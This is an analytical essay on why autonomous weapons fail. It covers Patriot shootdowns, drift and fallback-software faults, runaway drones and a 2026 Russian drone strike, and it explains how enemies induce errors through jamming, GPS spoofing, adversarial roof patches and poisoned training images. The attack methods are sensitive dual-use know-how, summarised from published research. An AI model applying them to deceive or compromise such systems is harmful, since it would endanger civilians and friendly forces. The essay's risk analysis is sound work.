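At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery's crew mistook the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The battery's rules allowed it to fire at such missiles in self-defence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the misidentification was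 the immediate cause and that several other factors contributed.

The Tornado's identification equipment was one factor. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal from friendly forces. FlightGlobal (2004) reported from the British inquiry that the Tornado's transponder probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working. A friendly jet with a dead transponder sends no reply, so the battery could not use this signal to tell it from an enemy missile.

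The battery also had no proper connection to the rest of the force, because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. It was therefore operating in what the military calls autonomous mode, which means that a battery works without its headquarters, not that it works without operators. This isolation seems more likely to have removed a chance to correct the wrong classification than to have caused it, although a later FlightGlobal article presents the isolation as the cause. The British inquiry also blamed the Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the crew's training.

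*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that the transponder failure caused the Patriot to misidentify the jet. But the British government treated the transponder as one of several contributory factors, and The Register (2004) described inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them. Both accounts can be right, because either a working transponder or better classification criteria might have prevented the shot.

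On April 2, a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that one of the two aircraft had been classified as an attacking ballistic missile. That aircraft must have been White's. This error is harder to understand than the one in the Tornado case, since a ballistic missile near its target falls steeply and much faster than a jet flying home. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed, while the Army's investigation was still secret. The Board did not settle the question in its public summary and said that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

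In the 30 days of war the Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so 2 of their 11 targets were friendly aircraft. The Board counted about 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition flights. (The U.S. Army counted 54 batteries, of which 41 were active-duty Army and 13 were coalition units.) The error rate was therefore 18 percent of engagements, or one in 20,500 flights. The rate per flight somewhat understates the risk, because many of those flights probably never came near a Patriot. But a rare mistake could still make up a large share of engagements, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged.

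In a war with 900 enemy missiles and 410 friendly flights, the same error rate per flight would give an expected 0.02 friendly aircraft shot down. The Patriot's procedures suited a war like that. According to the Board, its operation was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, as they would need to under heavy missile attack. It had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had atrophied.

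The shootdowns are useful evidence about unsupervised weapons even though these batteries had operators, because an operator can correct the software only with information that the software lacks. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a wrong classification, no reply from the transponder and no proper link to headquarters. The Board wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", and that in some cases even the link to its battalion, its closest connection, was weak. An uncrewed weapon out of contact would have the same poor information and no operator to question it.

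People also make this kind of mistake when automation plays little part. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

### Position error that grows

A weapon's position error may grow faster the longer it flies without satellite navigation. If an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, reads too high by a constant *b*, the position error after *t* seconds is roughly ½*bt*², at least for the first ten minutes or so. If *b* is 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the error is 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. A safety margin that grows by the same amount each minute will eventually be too small for this error.

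Cheap drones may depend on a compass and an airspeed sensor instead, and then wind is the main problem. An unmeasured crosswind of 5 metres a second carries the drone 3 kilometres sideways in ten minutes. When the drone calculates that it has reached the middle of its area, it finds a vehicle of the right type, confirms that its estimated position is inside the boundary and attacks. The recogniser and the boundary check both worked correctly, but the estimated position was wrong by 3 kilometres, so the vehicle may be outside the intended area and belong to a friendly unit.

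After such an attack, the wreck lies some distance from the last position in the drone's records. If satellite signals return during the flight, the estimated position jumps, and the size of the jump shows how much error had built up. Drones that flew the same route in the same wind should all be off in the same direction. The records may show when the satellite signal disappeared, but not necessarily why.

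Clocks can drift in a similar way, as one did in the Patriot battery at Dhahran that failed to stop an Iraqi missile in 1991.

### Faults in the fallback software

Fallback software runs only when the link is lost, so crews with reliable radios may rarely see it run, and mistakes in it can stay hidden for a long time. For example, a drone may be set to return home when nobody has loaded the home position. If the software treats the missing coordinates as zero, the drone will head for a point in the Atlantic off West Africa. A drone may also have the right home position but a return altitude lower than a ridge on the way.

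Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous internal testing has reduced to 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases. At the lower rates, 20,000 lines of fallback code would still contain 2 to 10 errors. Most would probably do little harm, but an error that takes effect only in rare circumstances can be severe. One such error shut down the computers of eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line.

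On August 2, 2010, a little over an hour into a test flight in southern Maryland, operators lost their link to a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. Its software was meant to fly it back to base if the link was lost, but it kept flying for about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control after roughly half an hour and landed it safely. The helicopter was unarmed and nobody was hurt. The Navy blamed a software fault.

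Anyone who knows the planned fallback and can follow the aircraft on radar may notice such a fault within minutes, because the aircraft isn't turning for home. A small drone over a battlefield may be too low for friendly radar, in which case the fault is visible only in the drone's records. If these show that the software registered the lost link but did not start the planned action, the fault is probably in the fallback code. If the software never registered the loss, the fault is in the part that monitors the link, and throughout the outage the weapon may have kept permissions that depended on a live link.

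### Failure to stop

A weapon can also keep going past the time or place where it should have stopped, often because the stopping mechanism depends on something that has already failed. For example, a frozen computer can't run the timer that should trigger self-destruction. Designers can put the timer on a separate circuit with its own battery, but that circuit then needs checking too.

On August 16, 1956, the US Navy launched a Grumman F6F-5K, an old Hellcat fighter converted into a radio-controlled target, from Point Mugu, California. It stopped responding to its controllers and headed towards Los Angeles. The Air Force sent two F-89 Scorpion interceptors, each with 104 unguided rockets. Their automatic firing system didn't work, so the crews aimed by hand and fired all 208 rockets without bringing the drone down. The rockets started brush fires that burned about a thousand acres. The drone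 ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert near Palmdale.

Nobody died, and the attempt to stop the drone caused far more damage than the drone did. The controllers had lost radio control, which is an ordinary fault. It became an emergency because the drone had no reliable way to end its own flight before it ran out of fuel.

The Air Force had more success stopping a runaway drone over Afghanistan on September 13, 2009. Operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission, and it flew on towards the border with Tajikistan. An American F-15E fighter hit its engine with a missile. The operators then regained the link before the drone came down, and steered it into a mountainside. The Air Force's initial announcement described a loss of positive control but gave no technical cause, so it's unclear from the announcement whether the fallback software failed or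 the drone had no suitable fallback.

Neither aircraft was choosing targets, and in both cases pilots could see the runaway and fly up to it. Shooting down a small drone at treetop height would be much harder, and the people responsible might not know that they needed to. If a weapon is out of contact when its time limit passes, its commander can't tell whether it destroyed itself as planned or is still flying. The first evidence that it failed to stop may be a radar contact, a witness report or an explosion in the wrong place.

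### How much harm a failure can do

The same fault can do far more damage in one weapon than in another. Scharre's damage potential depends on how hazardous the task is, how long the fault goes uncorrected, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. The hazard depends partly on the choice of target. Other things being equal, a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only radars. Scharre contrasts a bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of ordnance with a small quadcopter carrying a pistol, and notes that both could be fully autonomous.

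Ammunition puts a ceiling on the effect of time, as with the armed boat and its twenty rounds. Even for a single-use munition, however, the area in which its one attack could happen keeps growing. For a weapon that flies at 150 kilometres an hour and may have turned in any direction, the area is a circle whose radius is speed multiplied by time:

| Time since last contact | Greatest distance | Area it could be in |
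|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.5 km | 20 km² |
| 10 minutes | 25 km | about 2,000 km² |
| 30 minutes | 75 km | about 18,000 km² |
| 1 hour | 150 km | about 70,000 km² |

Area grows with the square of distance, so a weapon out of contact for six times as long could be anywhere in an area 36 times as large. After an hour, that area is about the size of the Republic of Ireland. The weapon can't damage the whole region, but everyone in it might need a warning.

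The figures are upper limits for a weapon with enough fuel and no tailwind. A commander who could rely on the weapon to stay within 10 degrees either side of its last heading would have to consider only an eighteenth of the circle, or about 4,000 square kilometres after an hour. A predictable fallback has this practical benefit only if the fallback software still works.

Scharre also adds up the damage that all weapons of one type operating at once could do, since they run the same software and are likely to share its flaws. If fifty single-use munitions mistake one type of farm vehicle for a launcher, they could make fifty wrong attacks before the first report reaches anyone who can stop further launches.

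### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe the drone, a cheap winged model called the Molniya, was choosing its own final target. Experts think these are the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

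The drone apparently had no communication link to lose. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of The New York Times's investigation, it flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals, and investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian officials also said that the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. Five days before the strike, InternetUA had reported a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser's warning about another Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna.

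A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone selects targets, since it could fly to coordinates set before launch, as DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out. Such a drone could still use its Nvidia computer to match the camera's view to stored terrain images, so the article goes too far in arguing that it would have no use for the computer. The target-recognition code is stronger evidence, but the public knows about it only from Ukrainian officials' descriptions. The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Meduza notes that the wreck of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the Times article.

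If the investigators are right, Russian operators chose the petrol station and the software was meant to choose an object there, probably a propane tank. The drone would clearly be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition if it would attack any propane tank it recognised along the way, but if it would attack only the tanks at that station, someone could argue that the operators had selected a specific target group.

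It is also unclear whether the drone chose the wrong target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station and exploded short of its target. DroneXL adds that the building was a block of flats and that people were sheltering near the wall the drone hit. This points to a failure of navigation or obstacle avoidance. The software might already have correctly selected a tank, selected something else, or not yet selected anything. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, though pilots also hit buildings.

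It is also unclear whether the Russian commander would regard the deaths as unintended. The operators had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, where a direct hit could also have killed people. DroneXL cites the acting mayor, who counted 54 drone hits on the city's petrol stations and four deaths in the 24 days to July 27. If her figures include the July 6 strike, as the dates suggest, a drone that missed caused three of the four deaths.

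The colonel who commands the city's air defences told the Times that the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can fix them. They would probably struggle to find the cause of this one, because the drone had no transmitter and Ukraine has the wreck. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports that jamming or gunfire affected the drone in its last seconds, but neither rules it out.

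## How an enemy makes the weapon fail

An enemy can deliberately cause most of the failures that happen by accident. A weapon may miscalculate its position because of wind or false satellite signals, and it may overlook a truck because of fog or a printed pattern that someone has fixed to the roof. An enemy's methods differ in how much the enemy must know about the weapon and in whether the weapon's software could detect them.

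### Jamming that triggers the fallback

Jamming requires the least knowledge. If it blocks valid messages until a timer runs out, the weapon starts its fallback. The weapon is then working as designed, but the result is a forced error if the fallback is wrong for the situation, as when fifty munitions destroy themselves during a two-minute outage.

Jamming can also lead to unintended engagements if the weapon is allowed to attack without a link, even though noise can't make the software pick a target. Suppose a supervised weapon mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier on one flight in 100, and its operator catches nine out of ten of these mistakes. With a working link, it attacks an ambulance on one flight in 1,000. An enemy who jams every flight raises that to one in 100 without knowing anything about how the software recognises targets.

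A receiver can measure noise, so jamming is the attack a weapon is most likely to detect. But detection helps only if the designers have programmed a better response.

The fallback can also expose the weapon to a second attack. In December 2011, Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's link, which made it fly home on satellite navigation alone, and had then sent false navigation signals that brought it down in Iran. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) calls the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. According to the paper, some experts thought the attack might have worked if the drone was programmed to switch to open civilian signals when the military ones failed.

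Nobody has shown publicly that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason to check which sensors a weapon's fallback depends on, since jamming could leave the weapon relying on the one that is easiest to deceive.

### False positions

A spoofed weapon steers itself off course. Its receiver calculates a wrong position or speed from the false signals, and its autopilot corrects an error that doesn't exist. Its boundary check uses the same wrong position, as in the example of the friendly radar.

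Shepard and two colleagues at the University of Texas demonstrated this on June 19, 2012, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. Their target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a drone of about ten pounds, similar to those police forces used. It hovered at about 18 metres while the team transmitted false GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot made it descend sharply. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from drifting out of control. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) called it the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone in this way.

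The drone descended even though it had an altimeter. Its software took height from the altimeter, not from satellites, but it still used the false satellite measurement of vertical speed to predict the next height. A second sensor protects a weapon reliably only if the software compares the two readings and reacts when they disagree. If the software just blends them, a false reading can still do harm.

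To control the drone in the demonstration, the team needed to know its true position to within metres at every moment. Shepard and colleagues concluded that making a drone crash was not difficult with their equipment, but that controlling it precisely was. An enemy who only wants to protect a target from a weapon therefore has a much easier task than one who wants to steer the weapon onto a particular friendly unit.

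A weapon can detect some spoofing by comparing its satellite position with an estimate from its own motion sensors. If that estimate could be off by 180 metres after ten minutes, as in the earlier accelerometer example, a 3-kilometre disagreement is a clear warning, but a 100-metre one could be ordinary sensor error. The check therefore limits how large a position error an enemy can introduce undetected, but that limit grows during the flight as sensor error builds up. The check works only if the software hasn't been correcting the motion estimate with the false satellite data.

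A month after the test, Humphreys (2012), in *Taking It to the House*, told a congressional subcommittee that even the best defences against spoofing were not foolproof. He recommended adding a cryptographic signature to civilian satellite signals so that receivers could check where they came from. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, began offering such a signature as an initial service on July 24, 2025 (European Commission, 2025). A suitably equipped receiver can use it to verify that a navigation message came from Galileo and that nobody has altered it.

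Authenticating Galileo's navigation messages makes spoofing easier to detect but does not prevent it, and does nothing against jamming, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*. A receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive as well as what they contain, so a genuine message that arrives late can still mislead it. A second service, described in the Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, will authenticate the part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. The agency behind Galileo also plans to authenticate the navigation data that GPS broadcasts, according to the Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

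Designers can also prevent satellite spoofing by having a drone navigate by matching its camera's view to stored terrain images instead of using satellite signals. Ukrainian officials believe the Molniya does this. However, cloud or smoke can block the camera's view.

Attackers have made progress too. Humphreys warned in 2012 that software-defined radios were putting spoofing within reach of ordinary criminals. His team had used spoofing to move one hovering drone over a test range. By 2026, Ukraine was accusing Russia of diverting long-range attack drones into other countries.

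### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

On May 7, 2026, two Ukrainian drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot 40 kilometres from the border, damaging four empty tanks. Nobody was hurt, but Latvia's defence minister lost his job. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that Ukraine had sent the drones to hit targets in Russia and blamed the strike on "Russian electronic warfare deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones". Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls this the strongest public confirmation yet of a tactic suspected since March, when Ukrainian drones came down in all three Baltic states.

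The statement is good evidence that Ukraine believes its drones are vulnerable, since admitting this is embarrassing. It is weaker evidence that Russia steered them, because Ukraine had a reason to blame Russia for damage to a friendly country, and "electronic warfare" covers both jamming and spoofing. If jamming had only blocked satellite navigation, an unmeasured crosswind of 5 metres a second would have carried a drone 40 kilometres off course in a little over two hours. A drone flying from Ukraine to Latvia by way of Russia would probably have been in the air for longer than that. Sybiha's explanation also doesn't account for why the drones hit a fuel depot. They may have hit it by chance, or they may have carried software that recognised fuel tanks.

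Drones were still straying six months later. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four entered Baltic airspace on the night before November 11, during Ukrainian strikes on north-western Russia. NATO scrambled jets, and authorities briefly told people to take shelter, including in Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000.

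A loss rate can't be calculated from these incidents without the number of drones Ukraine launched, and they omit every drone that went off course and fell inside Russia. A limited search found no measured share of Ukrainian drones lost to electronic warfare. It also found no controlled test of whether terminal guidance, the onboard software that keeps a drone on its target after the link fails, reduces those losses. CSIS's finding that AI helped Ukrainian drones with the last stretch of navigation suggests that terminal guidance does reduce losses, but doesn't show by how much.

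The perfect hit rate reported for Auterion's flight computer comes from product tests and covers only the end of the flight. In a hypothetical group of 100 drones, 30 keep their link throughout, 30 lose it after the operator has selected a target and 40 lose it before. Perfect terminal guidance might raise the number of hits from 30 to 60, but it can't help the 40 drones that have no selected target. If the enemy moves jammers forward so that 20 of the 30 drones that lost their link after target selection now lose it before, the total drops to 40. The benefit therefore depends on where the enemy puts the jammers as well as on the software.

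### Decoys and misleading images

A decoy can make a weapon attack the wrong object even when its recognition software is working properly. If an inflatable tank has the right outline, the software labels it "tank", the score passes the threshold and the weapon destroys it. The software can't detect the mistake unless it also checks for a property the decoy lacks, such as engine heat. If the decoy stands where an explosion will hurt bystanders, the enemy benefits from that harm as well as from the wasted munition.

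False signals can have the same effect on radar. In Scharre's account of the shot that killed Nathan White in 2003, the Patriot first detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, possibly caused by how the force had arranged its own radars. The crew brought the battery to readiness without realising that it would then fire automatically, and the interceptor hit White's jet for reasons that investigators could not establish. The Defense Science Board's summary differs, saying that the system classified an aircraft as a missile. If Scharre is right, interference accidentally produced the kind of false detection that an enemy might create with a false radar echo.

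An enemy may be able to fool image recognition with something that doesn't look like a target. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018) describes a turtle whose markings made computer vision systems identify it as a rifle. Researchers produce such patterns by computing which changes to an image move a network's score the most in the direction they want.

Recent experiments on aerial images have mostly tried to hide vehicles. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used full knowledge of a detector that finds cars from above to compute patterns that would fool it. They first pasted these patterns onto the roofs of cars in stored images. The detector's mean average precision, which rewards finding the cars without raising false alarms, fell from 56 percent to 6 percent. A random pattern cut it to 20 percent,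 so most of this loss came from covering the roof at all. The computed pattern had a larger advantage over the random one in reducing the detector's confidence that a car was there, which fell by 73 percent with the computed pattern and 29 percent with the random one.

The effect also occurred outdoors, but its strength varied. Woo and Lee cite an earlier study in which printed patterns on real roofs, viewed by cameras 40 to 60 metres up, cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. A pattern laid on the ground around the car had reduced confidence the most in the computer test, but outdoors it was less effective than the roof pattern in the same street. Anyone relying on the computer test alone would therefore have misjudged which attack was the most dangerous.

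In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) also put printed patterns on car roofs and compared detectors with different training. They measured each detector's average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a car was present. Detectors usually report an object only when their confidence is above 0.5.

| Training of the detector | Car without pattern | Car with printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| General aerial images of cars | 0.83 | 0.01 |
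| The same, then images of the test street | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the new defence | 0.92 | 0.75 |

For the defence, Wang and colleagues blacked out the background of some training images, so that the detector had to learn from the car itself, and put random patterns on the cars. This helped a great deal, but it made the detector less confident about ordinary cars in images blurred to imitate motion. Its confidence was 0.65, against 0.95 for the detector with street training but no defence. In computer tests, patterns designed to defeat the defence could still push the detector's average confidence just below 0.5.

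A detector can become less confident about a car and still be able to find it. In the computer version of the test, a pattern cut the street-trained detector's confidence from 0.96 to 0.36, but its average precision stayed at 0.99, which means that the cars still scored higher than almost everything else in the images. With a lower threshold, the detector would have found most of them, but on a busier street it might also have mistaken sheds for cars.

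The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because both used the same detector design, trained it on the same collection of aerial car images and filmed a side street and a car park. Neither tested military vehicles or a weapon in flight. They make it likely that a printed pattern can hide a vehicle from a detector the pattern's maker has studied, at least from a few tens of metres up. They don't show that a pattern can make a weapon attack an object the enemy chooses, although hiding one vehicle can do this if the weapon attacks whichever remaining object scores highest.

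The weapon would probably not detect the attack, because a hidden car and an empty road both produce low scores. Wang and colleagues tried a program that looks for suspicious patterns and masks them. In one image, the program found only one of two patterns, and the detector still missed the car whose pattern had been masked.

### Predictable behaviour

An enemy can cause an error without sending anything false, by exploiting what a system predictably does. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking. One of his examples is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with using such programs to manipulate the market, and a regulator held that his conduct was at least significantly responsible for an imbalance that contributed to the crash. Other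 researchers think several causes combined.

A weapon's rules can be just as easy to exploit. Suppose the armed boat with twenty rounds fires at any fast craft that comes within a kilometre. An enemy who knows this can send twenty cheap remote-controlled boats, then attack with real ones once the ammunition is gone. Every shot follows the rules, because each decoy really is a fast craft within a kilometre. A human operator might suspect a trick after the fifth boat, but the software would keep firing unless its designers had anticipated the trick and given it a rule to prevent it, such as keeping some rounds in reserve.

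The same reasoning applies to how the weapon behaves during and after an outage, including when it regains its permissions. An enemy can learn the rules for this behavior without seeing the code, for example by watching three drones in a week turn for home at the same distance from the same jammer.

### Intrusion into software and supply chains

The most flexible attack is to change the weapon itself. An enemy might exploit a software flaw to alter the code, hide a back door in a commercial component, or tamper with the images used to train the weapon's image recogniser. If the images were tampered with, engineers could train, test and install the recogniser without knowing that it had learned to ignore a certain marking. The weapon might then act wrongly months later, when it encounters that marking.

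An enemy may have many opportunities to make a weapon fail. Vignard's 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, cites a 2014 review in which the Pentagon's chief weapons tester found significant vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems tested. The review is old and covered weapons in general, so it can't show how common such vulnerabilities are in current autonomous weapons. But Vignard also argues that more autonomy brings more software, much of it from civilian suppliers, and that argument still holds.

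Vignard also argues that a long period out of contact gives an enemy more time to find and exploit a flaw in a weapon, while its operators can't tell that anything is wrong or send a repair. This is convincing for a boat or an underwater vehicle on a patrol of several weeks, but less so for a drone on a twenty-minute flight, because a weapon with no working link also offers an intruder fewer ways in. For short flights, the greater danger is probably that an enemy altered the weapon before launch.

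A weapon may be unable to detect that it has been compromised, because the altered software can also produce its health report. Separate hardware can check before launch that the code carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. This check would catch a replaced program, but not a neural network trained on images an enemy had tampered with, because the manufacturer would have signed that network without knowing about the tampering.

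Operators with a working link might notice strange behaviour, but Vignard points out that people used to software finding surprising solutions may not treat a surprise as a warning. Eckersley likewise expects people far from a weapon to take longer to realise that an enemy has taken it over.

### How a forced error differs from a mishap

A mishap happens when the conditions for it coincide by chance, but an enemy can arrange those conditions deliberately. Suppose a recogniser mistakes one model of farm truck for a missile launcher, but only in low sun and from one direction, and that in normal service this happens on one flight in 10,000. An enemy who discovers the mistake can park such a truck in the right place and wait for evening. The normal rate is then a poor guide to how often the mistake will happen.

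The enemy also chooses when the weapon fails. Low sun comes every clear day, whether or not anyone important is near the truck, but an enemy who wants to damage an alliance, the risk Gallego raised, can wait until an allied convoy is passing.

If the trick works, the enemy can use it repeatedly on every weapon running the same software until engineers change that software. Scharre argues that people in the same situation often come to different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, whereas identical programs probably will. Eckersley likewise warns that an enemy who can seize control of one drone may be able to seize all of them.

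Redundancy, the usual protection against faults, may therefore fail against an enemy. If a weapon has three identical satellite receivers and each independently breaks down on one flight in 1,000, all three break down together on one flight in a billion. But a spoofer deceives all three with the same signal. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats every copy. A different kind of sensor, such as a camera that recognises terrain, protects against spoofing much better than a fourth receiver.

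*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) recommends similar variety in recognition software, so that an enemy who captures one model can't rely on it to understand the others. Vignard notes that weapons with different software are harder to make work together. They also need more testing, and some variants will be worse at recognising targets.

A forced error may benefit an enemy beyond the damage it causes. Vignard suggests that a force might ground a whole class of weapons while it investigates whether a fault, a person or an enemy was responsible. One successful trick could then take hundreds of weapons out of use for weeks, even if the enemy couldn't have repeated it.

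### What limits the enemy

An enemy often has to guess how the weapon works, which gives the weapon some protection. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a pattern computed for one network reduced the confidence of a smaller network of a newer design only from 0.66 to 0.55. The protection is weaker if both sides start from the same public model. Feldman and colleagues warned that an enemy could download such a model and look for weaknesses that would remain after the weapon maker trained it further. The street-trained detector supports their warning, because the pattern that reduced its confidence to 0.36 in the computer test had been computed for the version without street training.

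An enemy can also learn how to fool the weapon by studying wreckage. Ukrainian officials say they recovered readable target-recognition code from the Molniya. Anyone who has such code can test patterns and decoys against it without waiting for another drone.

An enemy who knows the weapon well may still not find out whether an attack worked. The Texas team knew where its drone was and could watch it descend. A soldier who has put a pattern on a truck sees only that a munition flew past. The pattern may have hidden the truck, or the munition may have been heading for something else. Unable to tell which, the soldier can't improve the pattern and may come to trust one that does nothing. Jamming can make this worse by also blocking transmissions that might have shown an eavesdropper what the weapon was doing.

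The enemy may also be unable to control what the weapon hits instead. A drone diverted from a refinery may hit a town in the same country, and a munition that misses a hidden tank may hit the field kitchen behind it. False satellite signals can mislead other receivers in range, and Humphreys warned Congress that they endanger crewed aircraft and ships. If Russia did divert the drones that hit Latvia, it protected its own targets by sending explosives into a NATO country. The tanks at the Latvian depot happened to be empty.

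## Why the time and circumstances of failure are hard to predict

Before launching a weapon that may lose contact, a commander would like to know how likely it is to fail, and when and where. Tests and past flights provide only part of this information, because weapons encounter far more situations in use than anyone can test beforehand, and an enemy can steer them into the situations where they fail.

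### Few trials and many encounters

Even if a weapon behaves correctly all 300 times that testers cut its link, it may still fail in a later outage. A weapon that fails in one outage out of 200, on average, has a 22 percent chance of passing all 300 trials.

A cautious tester therefore asks how high the weapon's failure rate could be and still plausibly produce no failures in testing. If the chance of failure is *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 percent, so a commander who launches 500 of these weapons can't rule out five failures.

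Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting new keyhole operations with no serious complications. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. These figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The bound is higher for a small series because fewer operations leave more uncertainty about the true rate, not because the operation is more dangerous.

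One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent, and the testers would need about 474 trials in all, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 percent. To support a failure rate of one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 trials with no failures.

Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives 275 million miles as the test distance required without a fatal crash. By the 3/*n* rule, that distance supports a claim that the rate is no higher than about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If the makers already have sound evidence that the car is safe, combining it with the test results can cut the required distance to 69 million miles. Few weapon programmes could test on anything like that scale.

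Software updates make the problem worse. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a claim about reliability only if they were run on the same version of the software as the one in use. The US Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the 1990–91 Gulf crisis and war, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A force that reprograms its drones every month to keep up with enemy jammers has good reason to, but strictly speaking it must restart its count of failure-free trials after each update.

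Weapons can have a very large number of encounters in service. Suppose a recogniser mistakes a harmless object for a target once in 100,000 encounters, and all the weapons that use it have a million encounters in a campaign. The expected number of mistakes is ten, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. Yet in a test programme with 10,000 encounters, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be about nine in ten. The Defense Science Board made this point about the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and, as Scharre recounts, put the number of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft "in the millions".

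Even an exact failure rate doesn't predict when the first mistake will happen. If these weapons average one mistake per 100,000 encounters and have 1,000 encounters a day, the average wait for the first mistake is 100 days. But there is a 10 percent chance that it comes within 11 days and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 230. If the rate is constant, going 200 days without a mistake doesn't change the chance of one the next day.

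### Conditions that nobody tried

This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble actual use. If each of the 300 test flights lasted one hour, the testers have no data on the tenth hour of flight, so the 1 percent bound doesn't apply to it.

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery meant to protect the nearby air base did not fire because its computer was searching the wrong part of the sky. After the Patriot's radar first detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and ignores everything outside the range gate, a zone around that point. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time.

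The computer counted time in tenths of a second since its last restart, then converted the count to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer had room for only 24 bits. Its converted time was too small by about one part in a million. This is harmless after an hour, but the error grows for as long as the battery runs. GAO published these figures:

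| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the Patriot's range gate had shifted too far for the system to track a Scud, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

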